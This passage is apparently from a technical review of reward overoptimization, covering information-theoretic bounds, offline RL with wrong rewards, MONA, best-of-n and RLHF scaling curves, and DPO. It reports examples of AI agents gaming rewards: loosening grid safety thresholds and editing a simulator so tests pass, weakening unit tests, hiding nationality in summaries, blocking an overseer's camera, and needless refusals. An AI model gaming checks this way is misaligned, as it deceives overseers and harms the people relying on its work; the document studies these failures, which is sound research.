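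One of their examples is a coding agent that maintains the software of an electricity grid. An agent that acts at random does little damage, because even getting a code change accepted takes considerable skill. A very capable agent, rewarded for few outages and for passing periodic simulation tests, notices that most outages are protective shutdowns. It loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, then modifies the simulator so that the tests still pass. These changes increase both the proxy reward and the risk of a catastrophic blackout.

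Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe relative to two baselines. The "contemporary value" $V_0$ is the best expected true reward from a policy chosen without any information about the environment or the designer's wishes. For example, an untrained humanoid robot falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless. The "primordial value" $\bar V$ is the expected true reward when a capable agent maximizes a reward function unrelated to the true one. A superintelligent robot with such a goal might rearrange the world beyond recognition. In the situations that concern them, $\bar V$ is close to zero and far below $V_0$. Performance is catastrophic if it falls below a threshold $V^\dagger$ between the two.

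Their main theorem gives the least information that the proxy must carry about the true reward if the agent is to stay above the threshold:

$$I(r^*;\hat r)\ \ge\ \frac{1}{p}\;d\big(V^\dagger\,\|\,\bar V+\bar\sigma/2\big)$$

Here $d(a\,\|\,b)$ is the KL divergence, in bits, between two coins that land heads with probabilities $a$ and $b$, and $\bar\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the true reward when the agent pursues the unrelated goal. The factor $d$ grows with the number of bits needed to pick out one safe outcome. But the agent may be unable to produce that outcome, so the proxy also has to rank a long list of alternatives correctly. The list has roughly $1/p$ outcomes, where $p$ is the chance that a capable agent could produce a given outcome if it tried, averaged over the environments it might face, for the outcome with the highest average.

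Suppose the threshold is 0.5, $\bar V+\bar\sigma/2$ is 0.001 and $p$ is one in a billion. Then $d$ is about 4 bits and the proxy needs at least 4 billion bits. A recorded choice between two given outcomes gives at most one bit, so a designer would need at least 4 billion comparisons. Marklund and colleagues expect the real requirement to be far larger. They suggest that specifying a single outcome might take terabytes, and that the list might need millions or billions of outcomes. If a proxy has fewer bits than the bound requires, a sufficiently capable agent does worse than the threshold.

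The theorem assumes that the true reward is independent of which outcomes are attainable, and that the rewards of different outcomes are independent. Under the second assumption, learning that an edited test file is bad in one project would give no information about the next project. A further theorem allows some generalization by placing outcomes in known groups, where outcomes within each group share a true reward and $p$ becomes the chance of reaching a group. Marklund and colleagues argue that $p$ stays tiny in a deterministic environment if all the outcomes in a group are equally attainable.

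That last condition may not hold. There are an enormous number of exact histories in which the bug is fixed and the test file is untouched. Each is almost impossible to produce on demand, but a competent programmer produces one of them most of the time. With $p=0.5$ instead of one in a billion, the bound in the example drops from 4 billion bits to 8. Whether the theorem describes real systems therefore depends on how well a proxy can capture broad categories such as "honest fix" and how reliably a capable agent can reach them.

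### A limit that is neither too tight nor too loose

Marklund and colleagues conclude that a designer with a fixed objective has to limit the agent's capability, and that the right limit gives better results than no optimization at all. Their limited agent maximizes

$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}[\hat r]-D_{\text{KL}}(P\,\|\,P_0)$$

where $P$ is a distribution over policies and $P_0$ is a uniform choice among the best uninformed ones. This has the same form as the RLHF objective, with $\lambda=1/\beta$. They prove that, however few bits the designer can communicate, there is some proxy and some $\lambda>0$ for which the expected true reward exceeds $V_0$. The only condition is that some of the uninformed policies sometimes turn out better than others. They call the result Goldilocks' Law.

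The theorem guarantees less than the name suggests. It proves that a suitable proxy exists, but doesn't show that the designer's current proxy is suitable. It also gives no method for finding $\lambda$ and no minimum improvement over the baseline, which may itself have little value.

By a standard identity, as $\lambda$ increases, the expected true reward changes at a rate equal to the covariance between the proxy and the true reward under the agent's current distribution over policies. If this covariance is positive under $P_0$, a small amount of optimization raises the expected true reward. The improvement ends when the covariance under the new distribution reaches zero.

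The coding example shows both phases if the proxy scores an edit higher than an honest fix, perhaps because it also rewards short changes. Suppose 20% of attempts are honest fixes, with a proxy score and true value of 1. Another 0.1% are edits, with a proxy score of 2 and a true value of −1. The rest fail and score 0 on both.

| $\lambda$ | Average proxy score | Average true value | Share of edits |
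|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.1% |
| 1 | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.5% |
| 3 | 0.92 | 0.69 | 7.7% |
| 5 | 1.40 | 0.15 | 42% |
| 8 | 1.94 | −0.87 | 94% |

The true value more than triples before it collapses, while the proxy score rises throughout. A developer who sees only the proxy score cannot tell where to stop. Even at the best setting, edits are far more common than they were at the start, so the amount of optimization that gives the best outcome does not minimize gaming.

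Marklund and colleagues name early stopping and a penalty for deviating from a base policy as the two usual ways to impose such a limit. They also propose a remedy that doesn't limit capability, in which the designer keeps updating the proxy while watching the agent act. They leave open whether their theorem covers a model that developers train for a limited time and then deploy with fixed weights, since such a model no longer explicitly optimizes anything.

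### Good behaviour from the wrong reward

Offline reinforcement learning provides the most striking experimental support for removing search. An offline learner trains on a fixed record of situations, actions, rewards and next situations. It may overestimate an action missing from the record, and it cannot discover the error by trying the action. Many offline algorithms are therefore pessimistic about actions that lead outside the data. They lower the estimated value of such actions or keep the policy close to the recorded behaviour.

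In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) replaced every recorded reward with zero, a random number or the negative of the true reward, then measured the resulting agents by the true reward. They trained about 16,000 agents with five offline reinforcement learning algorithms. The datasets included 15 from D4RL, a benchmark of simulated robots that hop, walk or run, and 15 from Meta-World, where a robot arm does tasks such as opening a door or inserting a peg.

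The table shows D4RL scores for ATAC, one of the study's two provably pessimistic algorithms. A score of about 100 means expert performance. "Medium" data come from a mediocre policy, "medium-replay" data from many different policies, and "medium-expert" data from a mix of mediocre and expert policies.

| Dataset | Recorded behaviour | Plain imitation | True reward | Zero reward | Negated reward |
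|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium | 44.3 | 53.3 | 84.8 | 94.0 | 91.5 |
| Walker, medium | 62.0 | 68.1 | 86.8 | 76.6 | 72.7 |
| Hopper, medium-replay | 15.0 | 26.7 | 101.5 | 65.7 | 48.1 |
| Half-cheetah, expert | 88.1 | 92.9 | 94.0 | 92.4 | 93.1 |
| Half-cheetah, medium-expert | 64.4 | 67.9 | 91.5 | 46.4 | 41.0 |

On the first dataset, an agent rewarded for doing the opposite of the task still performed the task twice as well as the behaviour it learned from, and better than an agent trained on the true reward. Some of the manipulation tasks gave similar results. ATAC inserted the peg in 82% of attempts after training on the true reward and in 92% after training on the negated reward, compared with 58% for plain imitation.

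The hopper's reward helps explain this. The hopper earns a point for every step it stays upright, plus a bonus for forward speed, and an episode ends when it falls. Negating the reward penalizes every upright step, so the best response is to fall at once. But Li and colleagues had deleted the moments of falling from the data for the wrong-reward runs. Falling therefore led to states the data didn't cover, and a pessimistic learner avoided it despite the reward. With the negated reward, ATAC kept the hopper up for an average of 998 steps out of 1,000, compared with 457 in the recorded data. The longest runs in this dataset were also the best ones, so an agent that stayed up also scored well on the original reward.

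Li and colleagues' proof uses the same reasoning. A sufficiently pessimistic algorithm does nearly as well as possible on the recorded reward, and also on any other reward that agrees with the record inside the data and is very low outside it. A policy that often left the data would do badly on one of those other rewards, so the algorithm can't have learned it. In effect, the algorithm maximizes the recorded reward under the constraint that it stays within the data, a tendency they call a survival instinct. They say the data has a "positive bias" if, for every wrong reward considered, any policy that nearly solves this constrained problem is also nearly optimal for the true reward. With enough data, enough pessimism and a strong positive bias, the agent does nearly as well as possible on the true reward, whichever of those wrong rewards it received.

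The last row of the table shows what happens without that bias. Every half-cheetah episode lasts 1,000 steps, so reaching the end does not distinguish good running from bad, and the medium-expert data contain both. ATAC's score fell from 91.5 with the true reward to 41.0 with the negated one, well below the average of the data. The medium-replay data weakened the protection for a related reason. They offer many ways to stay within the record, and a learner with the wrong reward can choose a poor one. The same wide coverage helps a learner with a good reward, because it has more behavior to choose from.

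Stopping the agent from sampling new behaviour was also not enough to make it robust to wrong rewards. CQL, another of the five algorithms, had no more access to the environment than ATAC did. On the walker's medium data, CQL scored 81.4 with the true reward, 2.0 with all rewards set to zero and 14.5 with the negated reward. It failed almost completely with the wrong rewards, while ATAC was robust to them using the same data and no online search.

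In a separate test, Li and colleagues deleted every transition that carried a safety cost from 16 safety-benchmark datasets and trained ATAC on the rest. The agent kept within the benchmark's cost limit on nine of the 16 tasks. Its results were comparable to those of specialized safe-learning algorithms, but filtering out the unsafe transitions did not reliably prevent unsafe behaviour. A trained policy can still reach situations that the filtered data do not contain.

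The main experiments also used some knowledge of the true objective. For each dataset and each wrong reward, Li and colleagues tried up to four pessimism settings and kept the one with the best true score. They reported results from new training runs, so the scores do not come from lucky runs. But a developer without access to the true objective could not choose the settings this way. In Meta-World, they also ended each episode when the arm reached its goal. They note that without this change the data would generally have had no positive bias, because successes and failures would have lasted equally long.

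All five algorithms in the study were offline, so the contrast with online learning rests on earlier work about misspecified rewards. There is a clear reason to expect this contrast, because an online agent with a negated reward can try falling, find that falling earns reward, and do it again. Part of the offline result has independent support from Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023), who had also found that offline agents could learn well from zero or random rewards on the D4RL robots. Li and colleagues extended the finding to negated rewards and many more datasets, and explained why it also occurs with data from mediocre policies.

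These results do not carry over directly to DPO and similar methods, because DPO has no term that treats answers outside its dataset pessimistically. A language model trained offline lacks the mechanism that kept the hopper upright, unless its developers add one. Li and colleagues also warn that pessimism preserves the wrong behaviour when the data favour it. They give social prejudice in the data as an example, and note that relabelling the rewards would not easily correct it.

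### Searching within a step but not across steps

A developer can also remove only part of the search. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, do this for tasks with several steps. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with all the reward that follows it, so it can reinforce an early move whose only use is to make a later exploit possible. MONA, short for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, replaces the later rewards with an overseer's judgment of the action when the agent takes it:

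$$\text{ordinary: } r_t+\gamma r_{t+1}+\gamma^2 r_{t+2}+\dots\qquad\qquad \text{MONA: } r_t+\text{approval}(s_t,a_t)$$

Here $s_t$ is the situation at step $t$, $a_t$ is the action and $\gamma$ discounts later rewards. The overseer may think far ahead when judging an action, but training never reinforces the action for what it actually led to. The agent still samples its own outputs and learns from their scores, so this is online reinforcement learning with a shorter optimization horizon.

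Farquhar and colleagues compared the two methods in three settings:

- A language model wrote unit tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Ordinary training made the tests easier to pass, so the reward rose while the code became less correct.
- A language model summarized a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then used the summary to decide on the loan. The reward favoured decisions that discriminated by nationality, and ordinary training taught the model to hide the nationality in the wording of the summary.
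- An agent in a small grid world earned a reward for each box it pushed into a hole. The designers wanted only one box moved, and a camera ended the episode when it saw a box go in. Ordinary training taught the agent to block the camera first and then push in more boxes.

MONA prevented the multi-step exploit in all three. The overseer only had to avoid rewarding the step that set up the exploit, and could do this without recognizing the exploit itself. For example, an overseer who expects the agent to push one box sees no point in blocking a camera and so doesn't approve it, and the extra boxes pushed later don't add to the reward for blocking it.

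MONA's drawback is that it stops agents from learning unexpected good strategies as well as bad ones. If an odd design decision would help ten steps later, MONA reinforces it only if the overseer sees its value in advance. MONA agents therefore earn less proxy reward than ordinary agents where the extra reward comes from an exploit, and they can also do worse on tasks where the proxy is sound and the best plan is beyond the overseer's foresight. The size of this performance loss depends on how well the overseer judges plans.

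MONA does not weaken search within a single step. A coding model can still write a lookup table for the visible tests in one answer and receive the reward at once. The approval signal is also a proxy, which the model can learn to exploit with actions that only look sensible. Approval must also come from the overseer's own foresight. If overseers start approving actions because they tended to precede high rewards in the past, the agent can again benefit from blocking the camera.

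## How much do best-of-n sampling and online reinforcement learning overoptimize?

Gao and colleagues made the first careful measurements of overoptimization in 2022. They used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. In each of 100,000 pairs of answers, they labelled the answer that this model scored higher as the preferred one. They set aside 10% of the pairs for testing and trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimized a GPT-3-series policy with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy, using best-of-n sampling in some experiments and PPO in others. With both methods, the gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

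One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With a 12-million-parameter proxy, the best of 10 answers was "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was a sentence about a tornado, with a proxy score almost four times the sponge's but a gold score of −0.34. The best of 30,000 was about a pothole and had a gold score of 0.55, higher than the sponge's. The gold model evidently has flaws too, and the experiment does not measure any gap between its scores and what people want.

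### How far best-of-n moves the policy

Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against KL divergence from the initial policy. For best-of-n they calculated the divergence from n alone. Let $u$ be the fraction of the model's answers that score below a given answer. For a single draw, $u$ is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. For the highest-scoring of $n$ draws it has density $nu^{n-1}$, and the average of $\log u$ is $-1/n$. The divergence is therefore

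$$D_{\text{KL}}=\int_0^1 nu^{n-1}\log\left(nu^{n-1}\right)du=\log n+(n-1)\,\mathbb{E}[\log u]=\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}$$

| n | 1 | 2 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 60,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL in nats | 0 | 0.19 | 1.40 | 3.62 | 5.91 | 8.21 | 10.0 |

Drawing ten times as many samples adds only about 2.3 nats. The derivation assumes that the same answer almost never turns up twice. Beirami and colleagues prove that if no answer has a probability above $\delta$, the formula overstates the divergence by at most $2n(n-1)\delta$. With n = 1,000 and no answer more likely than one in a billion, the error is at most 0.002 nats, so the formula suits long free-form answers. It fails for yes-or-no questions. If a model has only two equally likely answers, best-of-n can move it at most 0.69 nats, but the formula grows without limit as n increases.

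### Two curves and their peaks

With $d=\sqrt{D_{\text{KL}}}$, Gao and colleagues found that these curves fit the gold score $R$:

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d)=d\,(\alpha_{\text{bon}}-\beta_{\text{bon}}\,d)\qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha_{\text{RL}}-\beta_{\text{RL}}\log d)$$

Scores are in standard deviations of the gold score, with 0 set at the initial policy's average. The coefficient $\alpha$ describes the gain per unit of distance, and $\beta$ (unrelated to the weight of the KL penalty) describes how quickly that gain erodes. The curves were found by trial and error, not derived from a theory, and the one for reinforcement learning can't be right near the origin, where its slope is infinite. The best-of-n curve, chosen using data up to n = 1,000, passed a demanding test by predicting the results up to n = 60,000. Rafailov and colleagues later fitted the reinforcement learning curve to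 offline methods.

Each curve peaks where its derivative is zero. For best-of-n, $\alpha-2\beta d=0$, so

$$d^*=\frac{\alpha_{\text{bon}}}{2\beta_{\text{bon}}},\qquad R^*=\frac{\alpha_{\text{bon}}^2}{4\beta_{\text{bon}}}$$

For reinforcement learning, $\alpha-\beta\log d-\beta=0$, so

$$d^*=e^{\alpha_{\text{RL}}/\beta_{\text{RL}}-1},\qquad R^*=\beta_{\text{RL}}\,d^*$$

The gain from best-of-n sampling falls back to zero at twice the distance where it peaks, which is four times the KL at the peak. For reinforcement learning, the gain falls back to zero at $e$ times the distance where it peaks, or about 7.4 times the KL.

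The next table works through an illustrative case with invented coefficients: $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.25$ for best-of-n, and $\alpha=0.6$ and $\beta=0.2$ for reinforcement learning.

| KL in nats | n needed for best-of-n | Gold score, best-of-n | Gold score, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 147 | 1.00 (peak) | 0.92 |
| 9 | 22,000 | 0.75 | 1.14 |
| 16 | 24 million | 0 | 1.29 |
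| 55 | Out of reach | – | 1.48 (peak) |
| 100 | Out of reach | – | 1.39 |

In the real experiments, larger proxy reward models gave higher peaks, and the coefficients changed smoothly enough with size to predict the peak. More comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000. Below that, reward models of every size did little better than chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters started from a higher gold score and gained less than one with 1.2 billion, but both peaked at almost the same KL and had almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. This result comes from only two policy sizes, both far smaller than current frontier models.

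### Why KL cannot rank the two methods

At 9 nats in the illustrative table, best-of-n is well past its peak while reinforcement learning is still improving. KL grows at very different rates in the two methods, so this is not evidence that reinforcement learning games less. Best-of-n needs 22,000 draws per prompt to reach 9 nats, whereas a reinforcement learning run can reach it early in training. Gao and colleagues found that without a KL penalty, KL in reinforcement learning grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, whereas in best-of-n it grows roughly with the logarithm of n.

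The two methods looked more alike when compared at equal proxy score, but reinforcement learning reached a higher peak in gold score. Reinforcement learning, which involves more rounds of search, therefore produced the better policy if someone stopped it in time. The compute needed for extra draws naturally limits best-of-n, whereas a reinforcement learning run passes its peak if it continues.

Gao and colleagues set the KL penalty to zero in their main experiments and varied it in a separate one. At a given KL, policies trained with a penalty had higher proxy scores than those trained without one but no better gold scores, so the gap between the two was wider. A stronger penalty made the run settle at a smaller KL, and its gold score there was about the same as an unpenalized run's at that KL, so the penalty had the same effect as early stopping. They warned that this result could be particularly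 sensitive to the training settings. PPO's built-in limit on each update seemed to cause less overoptimization than the explicit penalty, and they could not explain why.

### Why the true score falls

Goodhart's law holds that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Gao and colleagues used a taxonomy by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant that divides the law into four effects, two of which matter most for the curves.

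Regressional Goodhart comes from noise. Suppose the proxy score is the true score $X$ plus an independent error $Z$, both normally distributed with mean zero. Among answers with proxy score $c$, the average true score is

$$\mathbb{E}[X\mid X+Z=c]=c\cdot\frac{\operatorname{Var}(X)}{\operatorname{Var}(X)+\operatorname{Var}(Z)}$$

If the error varies as much as the true score does, an answer with a proxy score of 4 has an average true score of 2, so half of the apparent gain is luck. An answer with a proxy score of 6 has an average true score of 3, so more selection still helps. Noise of this kind makes the selected answer's proxy score too high, but more selection never lowers the average true score.

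Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimization moves outputs away from those on which the proxy was accurate. If longer answers were always better in the comparisons, the reward model may score answers higher the longer they get, without limit. Selection then produces answers far longer than any in the data, at lengths where adding more is useless or harmful. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall in gold score to this effect.

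Causal Goodhart arises when the proxy relies on a feature that correlates with quality but doesn't cause it. For example, informative answers tend to be long, but padding an answer doesn't make it more informative. In adversarial Goodhart, the policy manipulates the proxy. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to do this and warned that their curves might not hold for models that could.

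Later theoretical work specifies more exactly which kinds of error are harmful. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, distinguish light-tailed errors, whose extreme values are at least exponentially rare, from heavy-tailed ones, whose extremes are more common. Suppose the chance that the error exceeds $t$ is $1/t^2$, which is heavy-tailed. A policy that raises the probability of errors above 1,000 from one in a million to one in 1,000 adds at least 1 to the average proxy score, with a KL divergence from the reference policy of about 0.006 nats. Raising the probability of errors above a million from one in a trillion to one in a million also adds at least 1, with a divergence of only about 0.00001 nats. Some policies therefore have an arbitrarily high proxy score, almost no KL divergence and no more true value than the reference policy. With normally distributed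 errors, which are light-tailed, the same increase in proxy score requires more KL divergence as $t$ grows. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the error is light-tailed and independent of the true value, and the true value has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty can make the expected true value arbitrarily high.

They then examined two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The larger one's scores for answers from a Llama chat model were roughly normally distributed. They also searched for token sequences with extreme scores but found none worth exploiting. Using the highest-scoring sequence 1% of the time would require 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average score by less than 0.03. Heavy tails therefore don't seem to explain the fall that Gao and colleagues measured. Kwa and colleagues doubt the other assumption, that errors are independent of true value.

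Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, show how much depends on it. Let $Q(u)$ be the average true score of answers whose proxy score ranks at $u$. The expected true score of best-of-n is

$$V(n)=\int_0^1 Q(u)\,nu^{n-1}\,du$$

so n determines only how much weight falls on the highest ranks. With n = 64, nearly half the weight is on the top 1% of answers. They prove that $V$ can turn down only if $Q$ does. If the true score is bounded and the error independent, normal errors let best-of-n approach the maximum true score. Errors with exponential tails lead to a plateau, and heavy-tailed errors eventually bring it back to the average of a random draw. But if bad answers have more variable scores than good ones, even normal errors can push best-of-n below random selection.

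Suppose, for example, that half of a model's answers are good, with proxy scores that have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. The other half are bad, and their scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2. A good answer usually outscores a bad one, and most answers that score above 1 are good. But about one answer in 80 scores above 4, and 94% of those are bad. Above 6, bad answers outnumber good ones by more than 4,000 to one. A reward model can thus rank most pairs correctly and still give a bad answer the highest score out of a few hundred. In one of Gui and colleagues' simulations of this kind, the proxy ranked 83% of pairs correctly, yet best-of-n performance declined at large n.

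### How often best-of-n fails in practice

The fall is less common with recent reward models than the 2022 curves might suggest. Gui and colleagues studied 65 combinations of task and learned reward model from a public benchmark covering mathematics, science, general knowledge, coding and instruction-following. Failures among the top-ranked answers were rare, and all were in code generation. But the benchmark has only 32 answers per prompt, and a curve that rises up to n = 32 may still fall at n = 1,000.

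They also generated 256 answers to each of 500 competition mathematics problems. Accuracy showed no clear decline as n grew for any of the four reward models they tested when the model saw both the question and the answer. When they removed the question, the accuracy of the answers chosen by one model, Tulu, peaked at n = 4 and had fallen 6 percentage points by n = 256. The clear decline disappeared when they put a placeholder where the question had been. The candidate answers and the amount of search were the same throughout, so a small change in the input format was enough to cause the decline.

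Huang and colleagues used a much larger n, up to 8,192. They tested four reward models on grade-school mathematics problems, using Phi-3-Mini, a small Microsoft language model. The table shows the change in accuracy compared with a single draw, with margins of about one point either way. The last column shows results for a pessimistic selection rule they designed to prevent overoptimization.

| Reward model | Parameters | Best-of-8,192 | Pessimistic rule |
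|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | 1.4 billion | −5.6% | +0.9% |
| Gemma-RM | 2 billion | +4.1% | +5.6% |
| Llama-RM | 3 billion | +12.1% | +12.0% |
| ARMO-RM | 7 billion | +13.1% | +12.4% |

The same search made the model worse with the weakest reward model and much better with the two largest.

The pessimistic rule separates the number of draws from the strength of selection. It accepts an answer with probability proportional to the amount by which its score exceeds a threshold $\lambda$. A parameter $\beta$ fixes the threshold and so limits how much likelier any answer can become. Extra draws help the rule follow its target distribution more accurately, but they don't move the target towards the extreme scores. In best-of-n, n controls both the number of draws and the strength of selection. Huang and colleagues prove that best-of-n does worse on some problems as a result. If the scorer's root-mean-square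 error is $\varepsilon$, best-of-n falls short on these problems by an amount of order $\varepsilon^{2/3}$ even with the best choice of n, while the pessimistic rule's shortfall is of order $\varepsilon$. For $\varepsilon=0.001$, ignoring constants, the shortfalls are 0.01 and 0.001.

The experiments favour the pessimistic rule less clearly. Many of the differences across tasks were not statistically significant. Huang and colleagues also used the best $\beta$ for their own rule but left n at 8,192 for best-of-n. A developer who also tuned n might have done nearly as well with best-of-n.

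### How much optimization the data can support

Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons reduced overoptimization, but they couldn't fit a clean law to the effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. In their model, the true scores of possible answers are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. A developer has $M$ comparisons and a KL budget of $K$ nats, and a fraction $p$ of all possible answers suits any given prompt. The gain over the reference policy is then at most about

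$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(pM)\}}$$

The best of $m$ independent normal draws lies about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log m}$ above the average, and both limits follow from this. A budget of $K$ nats is enough to pick the best of about $e^K$ answers. $M$ comparisons give information about at most $2M$ answers, of which about $2pM$ suit the prompt. The smaller of $e^K$ and $2pM$ sets the limit. Aouad and colleagues also construct datasets and policies that come within a constant factor of this limit.

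They advise letting the KL budget grow as $\log(pM)$. A smaller budget wastes data, and a larger one risks optimizing errors in the proxy. Ten times as many comparisons justify about 2.3 more nats, which for best-of-n means ten times as many draws. The returns diminish quickly. If $pM$ is 1,000, the bound is about $3.7\sigma$, and doubling it would require raising $pM$ to a trillion. Since nobody knows $p$ for a real dataset, a developer can use the rule to adjust a budget that already works but not to choose the initial budget.

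Their experiment updates the 2022 design. The gold model is a Llama-based reward model with 70 billion parameters, and the proxies are Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. Qwen3-4B-Instruct generated the answers. They trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, then used 128 new prompts to find each proxy's highest average gold score over values of n up to 8,192. For the 0.6-billion proxy, a curve in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation between training-set sizes, compared with 80% for a curve in $\sqrt{M}$ and 57% for a straight line in $M$. They also randomized the labels to imitate inconsistent judges. About a third of the labels changed, and the $\sqrt{\log M}$ curve still explained about 95% of the variation.

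The evidence for the square root is weaker than the evidence for the logarithm. For the smallest proxy, a curve in $\log M$ without the square root explained 99.0%, and the difference between the two fits was not statistically significant. The square root fit significantly better for the larger proxies with noise-free labels. Aouad and colleagues increased $M$ by adding new prompts with 300 comparisons each, so the result applies to adding prompts and may not hold for adding comparisons on the same prompts.

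They repeated the analysis with an idealized version of KL-regularized reinforcement learning, reweighting the same 8,192 answers per prompt by an exponential of the proxy score. The law fitted almost equally well. Within a fixed pool of answers, the amount of data limited the gain in the same way for both selection methods. But because they did not train a policy, the test leaves out the compounding by which reinforcement learning reaches outputs that the reference policy would almost never produce.

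### Differences among online algorithms

Gao and colleagues used only PPO. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Yao, Wang and colleagues used other online algorithms to train Qwen3-VL models, which take images as well as text. The models had to answer harmless questions about images and refuse risky ones. A much larger model judged whether each response gamed the reward, for example by refusing a harmless question.

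One of the rewards depended mainly on whether the model had refused, and it penalized a wrong answer to a risky question more than a needless refusal. As a 2-billion-parameter model trained on it with GRPO, the reward rose steadily while the judge's rating fell by about one point out of ten. The judge classed 42.6% of the responses as reward hacking. Adding credit for overlap with a reference answer cut this to 25.5% with the same online search. A 32-billion-parameter model gamed both rewards less, at 18.3% and 11.9% respectively.

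Yao and colleagues compared GRPO with two related algorithms, using an extreme reward. The exact sentence "I'm sorry, I cannot assist with that request" earned 5 points, and most other responses lost at least 1. RLOO scores each answer against the average of the others in its group and doesn't divide by the standard deviation. DAPO is a variant of GRPO that, among other changes, sets the upper and lower clipping limits separately. Across models with 2, 4 and 8 billion parameters, GRPO's hacking rate was 48–53% and RLOO's was 67–68%. DAPO's rate fell as model size increased, from 67.2% (about the same as RLOO's) to 48.5% to 45.5% (slightly below GRPO's).

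All three algorithms were moving toward much the same policy. Yao and colleagues used a KL penalty weight of 0.04, so a six-point reward lead multiplies an answer's odds at the optimum by $e^{150}$. The optimal policy for this reward refuses everything. The hacking rates therefore measure how far each algorithm had moved toward that policy after two passes through 500 training examples, and they may be a poor guide to where a longer run would end. The training curves fit this reading, since RLOO reached high rewards fastest and GRPO slowest.

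Yao and colleagues suggest that GRPO was slower because dividing by the standard deviation shrinks extreme rewards. Suppose a group of eight contains one golden refusal with a score of 5 and seven ordinary answers with scores of −1. The refusal's advantage is about 6.9 higher than the others' under RLOO and 3.0 higher under GRPO. They didn't test this explanation separately, and it depends on the scale of the reward. With pass-or-fail scores, the same division gives a rare success extra weight. If one of eight attempts cheats successfully and the rest fail, its advantage is 3.0 higher than theirs under GRPO and 1.1 higher under RLOO. An algorithm that is less affected by a single huge reward may therefore learn a rare exploit faster in a pass-or-fail test.

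## Do offline preference methods overoptimize without sampling from the model?

DPO, IPO and SLiC train on a fixed set of comparisons, so a reward model's errors on new outputs can't affect their training, but they still overoptimize. Rafailov and colleagues showed this in 2024 using Pythia, a family of open language models, with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model to summarize Reddit posts, then trained it on 92,000 pairs of summaries with each of the three losses, using seven values of β. GPT-4 Turbo compared the trained models' summaries of 256 held-out posts with the summaries in the dataset. The researchers used each model's win rate, the share of comparisons it won, as a stand-in for the true objective.

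### Quality peaks early

With all three losses, the win rate rose and then fell as KL divergence from the reference policy grew. When β was small, which made the KL constraint loose, the win rate in most runs peaked within the first quarter of a single pass through the data, then declined while KL divergence kept growing.

IPO, which trains towards a fixed gap between the two answers, overoptimized less than DPO and SLiC and generally ended at a lower KL divergence for the same β. Of the model sizes tested, the 1-billion-parameter model moved furthest from its reference policy, and its performance began to decline almost at once. The 6.9-billion-parameter model declined less and showed little or no overoptimization with IPO.

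Rafailov and colleagues saw the same trends for DPO and SLiC in Gemma 2 2B on a dialogue dataset. In *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) used a gold reward model as the judge and found that performance peaked early in Llama-3.2-3B. With a loose constraint, most of the existing methods they tested performed best after training on 30–40% of the data. All these models have fewer than 7 billion parameters, so it is unclear how far the benefit of size extends.

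The curve that Gao and colleagues fitted to reinforcement learning also fits the offline win rates, with half the error of a quadratic in KL. But the curve they found for best-of-n, a quadratic in the square root of KL, fits about as well. The results therefore confirm that win rates rise and then fall as KL grows, but they don't show that offline training resembles reinforcement learning more than best-of-n.

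The usual training statistics did not predict the decline. A DPO-trained model has an implicit reward, $\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, and developers often check how frequently it ranks the preferred answer above the rejected one. For DPO and SLiC, this accuracy had little or no relation to the win rate. For IPO, the two were weakly related, but only because larger models did better on both. The loss was no better a predictor. Developers who want to stop training at the peak therefore need another measure of quality.

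### A loss with too many solutions

Each of the three losses depends only on how training has changed the log-probability of one answer in a pair relative to the other. Lowering both log-probabilities by the same amount leaves the loss unchanged and shifts probability to answers outside the pair.

Rafailov and colleagues give an example with one prompt and three possible responses. The data contain one judgment that $y_1$ is better than $y_2$, one that $y_2$ is better than $y_1$, and none about $y_3$. If the reference policy gives $y_1$ and $y_2$ equal probability, the DPO loss is lowest whenever the trained policy also gives them equal probability. The policy (0.5, 0.5, 0) therefore minimizes the loss, but so do policies that give $y_1$ and $y_2$ equal probabilities arbitrarily close to zero, and these approach (0, 0, 1). The table gives numbers for a reference policy of (0.45, 0.45, 0.10)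 and β = 1.

| Probability of $y_1$, $y_2$, $y_3$ | DPO loss, both judgments | KL from the reference, in nats |
|---|---|---|
| 0.45, 0.45, 0.10 | 1.39 | 0 |
| 0.50, 0.50, 0 | 1.39 | 0.11 |
| 0.01, 0.01, 0.98 | 1.39 | 2.16 |
| 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 | 1.50 | 0.05 |

The loss is higher for the last policy, which barely differs from the reference, than for the third, which almost always gives the unrated response. An explicit KL penalty would heavily penalize the third policy. DPO is derived from an objective with such a penalty, but its loss on a finite dataset doesn't measure that penalty.

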